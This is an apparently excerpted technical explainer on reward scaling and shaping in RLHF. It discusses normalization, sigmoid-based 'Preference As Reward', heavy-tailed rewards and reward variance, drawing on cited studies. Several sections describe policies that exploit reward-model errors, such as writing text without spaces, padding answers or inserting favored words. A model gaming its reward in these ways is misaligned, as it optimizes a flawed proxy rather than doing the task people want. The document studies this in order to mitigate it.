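Huang and colleagues documented many smaller choices that affect the reward scale, including how to initialize the reward model's new output layer. They drew its weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of features that the layer reads. If each feature has a variance of about 1, the initial scores have a variance of $d/(d+1)$, so their standard deviation is about 1 at every model size. OpenAI's original paper gave $1/(d+1)$, which Huang and colleagues identified as a typo by reading OpenAI's code. With the paper's value, the initial scores of a model with 4,096 features would have a standard deviation of about 1/64. Training changes this, but a single pass at a low learning rate may not erase the difference.

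Huang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used a bias to shift the scores so that human-written answers average 0. A critic copied from the reward model inherits the bias, so its predictions shift by the same amount as the reward and the first advantages don't change. Centring matters more for a critic that starts from the supervised model with a new output layer, because its first predictions are around 0 and an average reward of 5 would mean an average error of about 5.

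Even after centring, the flat −1 for unfinished summaries may not be a penalty at first, because zero is the average score of the human references and a policy's early summaries can be much worse. Huang and colleagues published two examples with scores from a 6.9B reward model:

| Summary of the same post by | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | −1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1B model before PPO | −3.4 | −4.0 |
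| 1B model after PPO | 2.9 | 1.3 |

If scores like these are typical, a policy at the start of training would get a higher reward for leaving a summary unfinished than for completing it. Multiplying the scores by 3 while keeping the flat −1 would strengthen this incentive. After PPO, the −1 works as a penalty, as intended. The final policies reliably ended their summaries, so the early incentive can't have done lasting harm, perhaps because the supervised model had already learned to end its summaries.

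The researchers also tested an optional step that they call reward whitening. Unlike Meta's version, it divides the rewards of all tokens by their standard deviation after the code adds the KL penalties. This scales the scores and penalties by the same factor, so the balance between them doesn't change. When the penalties are small, only about one token in 50 has a sizable reward, so the standard deviation over all tokens is about a seventh of a typical score. Dividing by it turns a typical score into about 7, whatever its original size.

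Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons with the reference summaries. Among summaries of similar length, they did about as well as policies trained without it, so whitening mainly changed the length. One possible cause is that the critic's targets became larger while the limit on its updates stayed at 0.2.

### Three sizes and two failed runs

Huang and colleagues ran the whole procedure at 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, with four random seeds at each size. In each run, the policy, reward model and critic were the same size, and all runs used the same learning rate. GPT-3.5 compared the policies' summaries with the human references. Win rates rose with size, and the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80% of the time. Two of the four 1B runs were the overoptimized ones described earlier, which wrote sentences without spaces.

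The reward model's scale is one possible cause, because a KL coefficient of 0.05 is stronger or weaker relative to each reward model's scores. The table converts the coefficient into standard deviations and shows how often each size of reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 about which of two summaries was better.

| Size | Standard deviation of scores | KL divergence that costs one standard deviation | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
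|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.66 | 33 | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 1.36 | 27 | 73% |
| 6.9B | 1.91 | 38 | 77% |

By this measure, the 6.9B policies had the weakest penalty and the best results, so an overly large reward scale can't explain why only 1B runs failed. The worse of the two failed runs reached a KL divergence of about 85, for a penalty of 4.25, or more than two and a half standard deviations of reward. The reward model's mistakes must have raised the run's reward by even more than that, since its total reward after the penalty was higher than in the other 1B runs.

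The 1B reward models' low agreement with GPT-3.5 is a more likely cause. They predicted human choices correctly 63% of the time but disagreed with GPT-3.5 more often than they agreed, so a policy that followed them closely was likely to do badly when GPT-3.5 was the judge. The choice of judge explains only part of the result, because text without spaces is bad by any standard.

It is unclear whether the small reward model or the small policy caused the failure, because their sizes increase together in these runs. Two 1B runs with the same settings did not fail, so the failure was also partly due to chance. The experiments with a fixed policy provide better evidence about the effect of reward model size.

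### One failure among 256 answers

Standardizing protects a run from rewards that are too large, but it can create large advantages where the rewards themselves are small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Reward*, describe an extreme case. Suppose 255 of the 256 answers in a batch earn a reward of 1 and the last earns 0. The mean is 255/256, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{255}/256$, or about 0.06. The normalized advantage of the one failure is

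$$\frac{0 - 255/256}{\sqrt{255}/256} = -\sqrt{255} \approx -16,$$

while each success gets about +0.06. In general, a single failure in a batch of $n$ gets $-\sqrt{n-1}$. In GRPO with eight answers per prompt this is only −2.6, so normalizing over a large batch allows much bigger outliers.

Dividing by 0.06 makes every advantage in the batch 16 times as large without changing their proportions. The problem is that normalization scales other batches differently. When half the answers succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division only doubles the advantages. As the policy improves, batches contain less to learn from, but normalization keeps the overall size of the advantages constant. Almost all of the update then depends on one or two answers, and a single wrong label can dominate it.

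PPO's clip doesn't fully protect against this. When an answer has a negative advantage but the policy has made it more likely since sampling it, the loss has no upper limit. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a token whose log probability rises from −10 to −0.1. The probability ratio is almost 20,000, so an advantage of −1 produces a loss of almost 20,000, and an advantage of −16 would produce one of about 320,000.

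The researchers trained a 7B model to judge which of two answers to a question, usually about an image, was better. They used Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that has no critic and normalizes advantages over the whole batch, without a KL penalty. Training was unstable and collapsed at around step 150. The loss became undefined, and the model produced garbled text up to the maximum length.

They limited the probability ratio to between 1/1,000 and 1,000 and set any normalized advantage beyond ±3 to zero. With both changes and a reward for reasoning that matched the verdict, training stayed stable. Removing either change made training less stable and the final model less accurate, so the inflated advantages were probably only part of the problem.

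Setting large advantages to zero can discard the most informative answers. If the rewards are only 0 and 1, a failure's normalized advantage is below −3 whenever 25 or fewer of 256 answers fail. Once the policy is right more than about 90% of the time, the filter would discard every failure, and the policy would learn only from its successes.

Normalizing with past rewards, as PPO-max does, produces less extreme values. If 90% of past answers earned a 1, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a single failure gets −3 instead of −16. Normalizing the advantages within each batch afterwards would bring back the −16, which is another reason to avoid combining these treatments. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests a different remedy, which is to set a minimum for the standard deviation in the denominator.

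### When the spread is mostly noise

Reward models give graded scores, so a batch with 255 identical rewards is unlikely. The problem described earlier with GRPO is a milder version, in which normalization gives nearly tied scores as much influence as widely spread ones. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as an answer's true quality plus random noise, which shows when this does harm. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for 92% of the variance in their scores. If it has a standard deviation of only 0.1, quality accounts for 10%, and normalization mostly amplifies noise.

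Leaving out the division by the standard deviation improved results in GRPO experiments with noisy, graded rewards, as it did for Amazon's Rufus-Air, but made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit for graded rewards in a small diagnostic run, where improvement was faster and the peak reward was higher.

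PPO usually normalizes over a batch of many prompts, so it doesn't give every prompt equal influence in this way, but it can still inflate the advantages of a whole batch. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested normalization over batches on reasoning tasks. When the rewards' standard deviation quickly became small, dividing by it inflated the advantages, and subtracting only the mean worked better. When the rewards stayed varied, training was stable with or without the division.

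*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) compares PPO and GRPO on a task where the policy calls software tools in several languages. When the researchers raised the weight of the token-level part of the reward from 1 to 3, the share of tool arguments in the right language fell from 72.6% to 50.8% under PPO but rose from 74.0% to 77.7% under GRPO. They suspect that PPO's normalization over mixed prompts handled the concentrated rewards badly. But this change also altered the balance between parts of the reward and gave PPO's critic larger targets to learn, a problem GRPO avoids because it has no critic.

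## Bounded rewards: training on the probability of beating a reference answer

A smooth curve is a compromise between standardizing reward scores and capping them, since it pays well for early improvements and less and less for later ones. Fu and colleagues, in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested such a curve in PPO and called it Preference As Reward. The policy's reward is

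$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is an answer to the same prompt from the starting model.

The reward is the probability, predicted by the Bradley–Terry formula, that the policy's answer beats the reference. Training on it maximizes the policy's predicted win rate against the model it started from. That rate begins at exactly 50%, because at first the same model writes both answers.

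Subtracting the reference score matters more here than with a linear reward, because the reward is a curve. The subtraction cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which would otherwise determine whether an answer lands on the steep or flat part of that curve.

The slope of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. Fu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.005. Under the optimal policy for that coefficient, one extra point of raw score multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{200}$, however high the score already is. With the sigmoid, raising the gap from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by $e^{46}$, but raising it from 5 to 6 multiplies them by only 2.3.

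The bound also limits how far training can usefully move the policy. The average reward starts at 0.5 and can't exceed 1, so at this coefficient the penalty for a KL divergence above 100 would be larger than any possible gain in reward.

### Seven rival methods on a 2B model

For their main comparison, Fu and colleagues used Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, and about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. Their reward model started from the same network and ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They ran PPO for one pass over the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger language model, then compared each policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

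| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Standardizing with a running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 |
| Clipping to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Regularized reward model | 0.0% | 1.45 |
| Separate outputs for length and quality (ODIN) | 0.0% | 1.36 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
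| Averaging the weights of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 5.06 |

(MT-Bench is a set of two-turn conversations that a language model grades out of 10.)

Win rates near zero mean the policies had broken down completely. For example, a policy trained on raw scores answered a request for slides about chips in aerospace with talk of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens".

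The sigmoid performed best, but the second-best method, rescaling by the minimum and maximum, suggests that the sigmoid's shape explains only part of its success. Rescaling is linear at any given moment. If the scores span 20 points, it divides them by 20, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as raising the KL coefficient from 0.005 to 0.1. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 with raw scores improved the win rate. The sigmoid shrinks the rewards too, by a factor of at least four. Since the table compares all the methods at one weak KL penalty, it favors methods that shrink the rewards.

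Clipping failed even though it bounds every reward. One likely reason is that its limits follow the running mean. As the policy's scores rise, the upper limit rises too, so the policy can keep getting higher rewards by exploiting the same mistake. Preference As Reward compares each answer with the starting model's answers, which don't improve during training, so its upper limit stays fixed.

The difference in shape became clearer when Fu and colleagues continued the three best runs for a second pass. Win rates fell with min–max rescaling and with averaged reward models, but stayed high and fairly stable with Preference As Reward. But the method had little effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer has more time to stop training. The reward also levels off during this period, and the developer can use that as a signal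 to stop without running outside evaluations.

The researchers compared several S-shaped curves to test the effect of shape. Centred versions of the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent both did better than uncentred ones. A bounded reward can still fail if the steep part of its curve is in the wrong place. The researchers also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right, with a slope of only 0.0004 at a gap of 0, where training starts, and 0.75 at a gap of 3. The policy learned slowly at first and overoptimized later.

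Even the ordinary sigmoid may flatten too late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted win rates matched those from DeepSeek-V3 only up to about 0.8. A prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum. Beyond that point, a policy can still gain up to 0.2 in reward by raising scores that no longer track quality.

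### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on about 43,000 helpfulness examples from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and used GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on raw scores overoptimized Gemma2-2B and caused Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B to collapse. The Gemma2-9B policy's win rate fell to zero. Preference As Reward kept all three runs stable. With Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward caused a collapse, and the two policies improved at similar rates.

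The method made less difference under GRPO. The Llama policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores and to about 0.62 with the sigmoid. The Qwen policy did slightly better with raw scores, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. Fu and colleagues think the algorithms differ because PPO uses a critic and GRPO doesn't. Large rewards make the critic's targets vary more, which makes its predictions worse and the policy's updates more erratic.

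They support this with a theorem that the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the theorem guarantees very little. Without the KL penalties, the reward for a whole answer is between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25, a much tighter bound. In their training curves, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid.

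GRPO's standardization may be another reason. Suppose four answers beat the reference by 4, 5, 6 and 7. The sigmoid compresses their rewards to 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, but dividing by the group's standard deviation spreads them out again, to −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. The policy still gets a strong push towards the highest-scoring answers, which the flat part of the sigmoid should have prevented. PPO normalizes over whole batches, which usually keeps such similar rewards close together.

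The judge, GPT-5-nano, seems reasonably reliable for the shaped runs. Two of the researchers labeled 200 comparisons from a Gemma2-2B run with Preference As Reward and preferred the policy's answer 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the judge. They didn't label comparisons from the runs with raw scores.

### Taking the logarithm of the probability

A year earlier, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, had proposed a reward that differs by one logarithm:

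$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

They derived it from the goal that the trained policy should write what the starting model would write, given that the answer is good. An answer is good if a person would prefer it to the reference. By Bayes' rule, the policy's probability for an answer should then be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times the probability that the answer is good. Under PPO's objective, the optimal policy's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the two agree if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good, which gives the formula above. A smaller $\beta$ raises that probability to the power $1/\beta$.

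Few readers would notice a difference between an answer that would beat the reference 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time, and the reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second answer relative to the first by 10 if the reward is the raw score, but by only 1.01 if it is the transformed reward.

The two curves behave almost identically for very good answers and very differently for very bad ones:

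| Score minus reference | Sigmoid | Slope | Log-sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | −5.01 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −2.13 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | −0.13 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.01 | 0.007 |

The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so slightly improving a terrible answer adds almost nothing to the reward. The log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line well below the reference, so the same improvement raises the reward by nearly the full gain in score. If one policy always ties with the reference and another beats it by 5 half the time and loses by 5 the other half, both average 0.5 under the sigmoid. Under the log-sigmoid, the first averages −0.69 and the second −2.51.

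A developer who wants to avoid occasional very bad answers may therefore prefer the log-sigmoid. But it has no lower bound, so an answer 20 points below the reference gets a reward of −20, which the critic has to fit.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 with PPO on HH-RLHF, using 220M reward models. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting policy and set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of those answers' scores. For harmlessness, the references were variations on "I can't answer that". They tried many KL coefficients and judged the policies with PaLM 2 and a larger reward model. At every KL divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards won more often than those trained on raw scores.

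This is better evidence for the shape of the curve than the comparison on Gemma2-2B because it compares policies at equal KL divergence. Merely shrinking the rewards should move a policy along the same curve of quality against KL divergence, as changing the KL penalty did in OpenAI's experiments. The transformed rewards led to a higher curve, so they must have changed which answers the policy learned to write. The policies trained on them wrote fewer answers with very low scores and fewer with very high ones. They also formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two habits that the reward models favored.

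Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Centring the scores without the log-sigmoid changed nothing, as expected. Applying the log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than using raw scores.

Fu and colleagues' poor result with the log-sigmoid doesn't necessarily contradict these findings. Most answers start out below the 85th percentile, where the log-sigmoid is steep, so it hardly shrinks the rewards. At a KL coefficient of 0.005, the effective penalty is therefore much weaker than with the sigmoid. Wang and colleagues chose the coefficient separately for each reward.

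The log-sigmoid is also useful for combining reward models. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Both answers have the same total raw score. Adding the log-sigmoids instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. This assumes that the two judgments are independent for a given answer.

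### When a tiny KL divergence buys unlimited reward

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the KL penalty can fail completely if some of the reward model's errors are large enough. They write the proxy reward as an answer's true value plus an error, and consider how often the starting model's answers have very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. They show that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

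For example, suppose that for every $t$ above 1, a share $1/t^3$ of the starting model's answers score above $t$. A policy could copy the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise pick from the answers that score above 1,000, whose average is 1,500. This raises the average reward by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15. Picking from answers that score above 100,000 only 0.01% of the time also raises the average by about 15, but at a KL divergence of 0.0024. As the threshold rises and the policy picks these answers proportionally less often, the gain stays the same and the KL divergence approaches zero. If the extreme scores are errors, people would find the policy no better than the starting model.

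Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist, not that PPO will find one. It holds whether or not the error is independent of the true value, but their reassuring result requires independence. If the error and the true value also both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit.

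A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing 0.01% of the answers can't raise the average reward by more than 0.0001. More generally, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.035 at a KL divergence of 0.0024. Each answer's reward has to be bounded separately, as in Preference As Reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying a sigmoid to the policy's average reward wouldn't fix the problem, because rare extreme scores could still raise the average.

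They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4B model based on Pythia and the 7B model Starling. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Since random samples rarely contain the most extreme cases, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 to the KL divergence and only about 0.02 to the reward.

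So these reward models seem to have light tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimization, so the overoptimization in OpenAI's experiments remains unexplained. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors aren't independent and that answers the reward model overrates also tend to be worse, a connection that bounding the reward doesn't remove.

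Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately created heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a 1.5B policy with GRPO against a 0.5B reward model and raised the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10, keeping its sign. This never changes the order of the answers, but at a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 while a score of 1 stays at 1. When the policy was trained on the transformed scores instead of the originals, a stronger reward model's ratings rose at first and then collapsed as the KL divergence grew.

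They suggest changing the penalty instead of bounding the reward. Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence, can penalize a model much more than KL divergence does for making a few answers vastly more likely. With this penalty, the stronger model's ratings rose and then levelled off. But they kept the penalty coefficient at 1, and the Rényi divergences they used are never smaller than KL divergence, so a stricter penalty could explain part of the improvement.

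### Why a curve cannot fix a wrong preference

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are both strictly increasing, so for a fixed reference they preserve the reward model's ranking of answers to a prompt. They therefore don't change its static accuracy or which answer best-of-n selects. If the reward model scores a padded answer above a concise one, the shaped reward is also higher for the padded answer.

Shaping can still help, as the earlier example with a dull, a good and a rare garbled answer (gold rewards 0, 1 and −2) shows. Suppose the reward model now gives them 0, 1 and, mistakenly, 6. For a fair comparison, the KL coefficients are chosen so that raw and sigmoid rewards both favor the good answer over the dull one by a factor of $e$. The optimal policy for raw scores then produces the garbled answer 69% of the time and earns a gold reward of −1.14. With the sigmoid, using the dull answer as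 the reference, the optimal policy produces the garbled answer 4.5% of the time and earns 0.61. But if both KL coefficients are divided by three, the garbled answer's share under the sigmoid rises to 38%, and the gold reward falls to −0.17. Because the sigmoid still ranks the garbled answer first, enough optimization will lead the policy to favor it.

Saturation is also a problem when the reward model is right. If nearly all the policy's answers beat the reference by 5 or more, the reward barely distinguishes a good answer from an excellent one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that rewards that vary little slow the policy's learning, and that earlier studies of transformed rewards didn't account for this. Kwa and colleagues raise a related concern about goals where extreme outcomes matter. For example, bounded rewards would not teach a trading system to treat a ruinous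 loss as worse than a large one.

The reference answer determines where saturation starts. Wang and colleagues explain that the log-sigmoid stops the policy's progress too early if the reference is too low, and has almost no effect if it is too high. Fu and colleagues found that one reference answer worked as well as ten, but all of them came from the starting model, so they become easy to beat as the policy improves. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), which takes its curve from economics, has a similar threshold and describes finding good values for it as crucial. Methods that only subtract a reference score avoid this problem because they never saturate, but they also don't limit extreme scores. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) groups one of these methods, contrastive rewards, with Preference As Reward.

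The reward scale still matters after shaping. If a reward model's scores are spread twice as widely, the sigmoid flattens at half the difference in quality. Replacing a reward model with a larger or more confident one can therefore change how early the policy stops learning, even if both models rank all the answers identically.

To change the ranking itself, the training process needs information that the original score lacks. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look through the policy's answers every five steps for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. It wrote a description of each habit, and a second model checked every new answer against the list. Each match cost the policy 0.5 points. They trained a 35B policy for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, on clinical counseling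 and on story writing, and measured quality with separate benchmarks:

| Training reward | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counseling replies began with "Okay". The penalties raised both the best score and the final one, which Preference As Reward mostly didn't do. No experiment has compared the two methods directly, though, and the penalties depend on a language model recognizing the habits.

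Other methods change the reward model or add a penalty based on its internal features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. In the features that remained, answers that exploited the reward model were far from the starting policy's answers, so the researchers penalized that distance during PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, the new reward model improved the policy, and the penalty improved it further.

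Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, kept updating the reward model during training and gave it the policy's internal activations as input. In runs with an 8B Llama 3 policy, the reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. Under GRPO, that policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.6%, compared with 29.5% when the reward model was frozen. The updates treated the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the preferred and rejected ones, with no new human labels, so the reward model could reinforce its own consistent mistakes.

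## When a more accurate reward model trains a worse policy

Passing a reward model's scores through a sigmoid changes the policy that PPO produces but not the reward model's static accuracy, so accuracy can't fully determine how good the policy will be. This matters when choosing a reward model's size, because developers usually pick a larger one for its accuracy.

### Moderate accuracy did best on a narrow task

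Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, used PPO to train policies against reward models of varying accuracy. The policies were three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, the largest with 770 million parameters. They were trained on QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset with 3,853 training examples in which a model uses supplied passages to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions.

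Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. All of them used Longformer, a small network for long texts, and they differed in how long they had trained:

| Quality scored | Training steps | Accuracy of the reward models | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 49% to 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 64% to 77% | 77.8% |
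| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 44% to 70% | 70.9% |

For each quality and all three policy sizes, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. The critic started from a separate T5 model, so the reward models can't have affected the results by giving some runs a worse critic.

Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. Ordinary overfitting of the reward model is unlikely, because it would have lowered test accuracy. However, a reward model trained for longer could still rely more on patterns that hold for the dataset's answers but not for the policy's. The rewards don't point to a single cause. Compared with the most accurate reward model, the most useful one gave rewards that were higher and more variable for relevance, higher but less variable for factuality, and lower but more variable for completeness.

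Chance may also have contributed. Each comparison included many reward models, so even if accuracy had no effect, the best policy would usually come from a model other than the most accurate one. The judges were also barely more accurate than the best reward models, so they can't reliably detect small differences between policies. The experiment is decent evidence that a few extra points of accuracy don't guarantee a better policy, but weak evidence that moderate accuracy is better in itself. It provides no direct evidence about the effect of reward model size, which the researchers didn't vary.

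### Reward variance

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues at Princeton offer a more precise reason why accuracy isn't enough. A policy learns from differences between the rewards of the answers it actually writes. They measure these differences by the reward variance for a prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently sampled answers.

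Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt equally often, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Let each answer have its own logit, the number that a softmax turns into a probability. The gradient of the average reward with respect to answer $i$'s logit is

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ the average reward. This gives gradients of −1/3, 0 and 1/3. If the scores are 0, 0.01 and 0.02 instead, the ranking is just as good, but the gradients are −1/300, 0 and 1/300. One step of plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 raises the best answer's probability from 33.3% to 44.8% in the first case and to 33.4% in the second.

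A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that learning will be slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that it can't. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy. Dividing the scores by 100 divides their variance by 10,000, which makes this minimum time about 22 times as long. They prove a stronger bound for a policy with a separate logit for every answer, as in the example. Under that bound, the minimum time becomes 100 times as long.

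A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, so the gold reward can rise arbitrarily slowly. The other ranks almost every pair incorrectly but gives one good answer a much higher score than the rest. The policy soon learns to write that answer, so the order of the others hardly matters. But in best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

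Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that easily separates poor answers from decent ones may give nearly equal scores to all of a strong policy's answers. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy.

The theorems assume exact gradients and very small learning rates, and the second and third also assume a separate logit for every answer. They describe how fast a policy improves early in training and don't imply that an inaccurate reward model is safe to optimize against for long.

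### What normalization does not remove

One objection to the three-answer example is that multiplying the smaller scores by 100 makes the two cases identical, and that advantage normalization or the Adam optimizer removes most of such a factor anyway. Razin and colleagues tried multiplying all the rewards in preliminary experiments, and it didn't change their results.

The theory matters more when reward variance differs between prompts. Suppose a batch contains answers scored 0, 1 and 2 for prompt A, and 0, 0.01 and 0.02 for prompt B. Dividing all the rewards by one standard deviation leaves A's spread 100 times as large as B's. Almost all of the update then comes from A, including random error from sampling only a few of A's answers. That error can easily be larger than the whole signal from B.

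Because of the KL penalty, the low variance of B's scores limits the final policy as well as the speed of learning. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and these scores, the optimal policy under A gives A's best answer almost every time, but the optimal policy under B gives B's best answer only 40% of the time.

PPO's usual normalization over a whole batch preserves this imbalance. GRPO's standardization within each prompt removes it, at the risk of amplifying noise.

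### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with RLOO because it needs less compute than PPO. RLOO is related to PPO but has no critic, and it compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the other answers to the same prompt. The policy was Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, and the gold reward came from another reward model, ArmoRM.

The experiment compared six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was the gold reward multiplied by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves every ranking within a prompt but leaves those prompts with almost no signal.

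| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

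The policy trained on the shrunken gold reward improved much more slowly than those trained with less accurate reward models. More surprisingly, training with one of the imperfect reward models raised the gold reward faster for the first few epochs than training on the gold reward itself. This advantage disappeared in longer runs, where the gold reward levelled off sooner with imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence.

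Across the six reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain in gold reward, while accuracy on UltraFeedback answers had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. However, six models are a very small sample, and the sixth was built to be accurate but to raise gold reward slowly, which lowers the correlation for accuracy. With a 1B policy, the correlation was only 0.41 for variance but 0.89 for the average.

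The researchers divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all prompts, so a variance of 0.26 in the table means that roughly 26% of the total variance is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't earn reward from it because it doesn't choose its prompts. Some of this between-prompt variance may come from the arbitrary constant that Bradley–Terry training allows for each prompt. When the researchers normalized by the spread within prompts instead, the correlation between variance and gold reward for the 1B policy fell from 0.41 to 0.28. The correlation between variance and the gain in proxy reward was still 0.94.

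They also trained several policies against four public reward models. The table shows the gain in gold reward for three of the policies, next to each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
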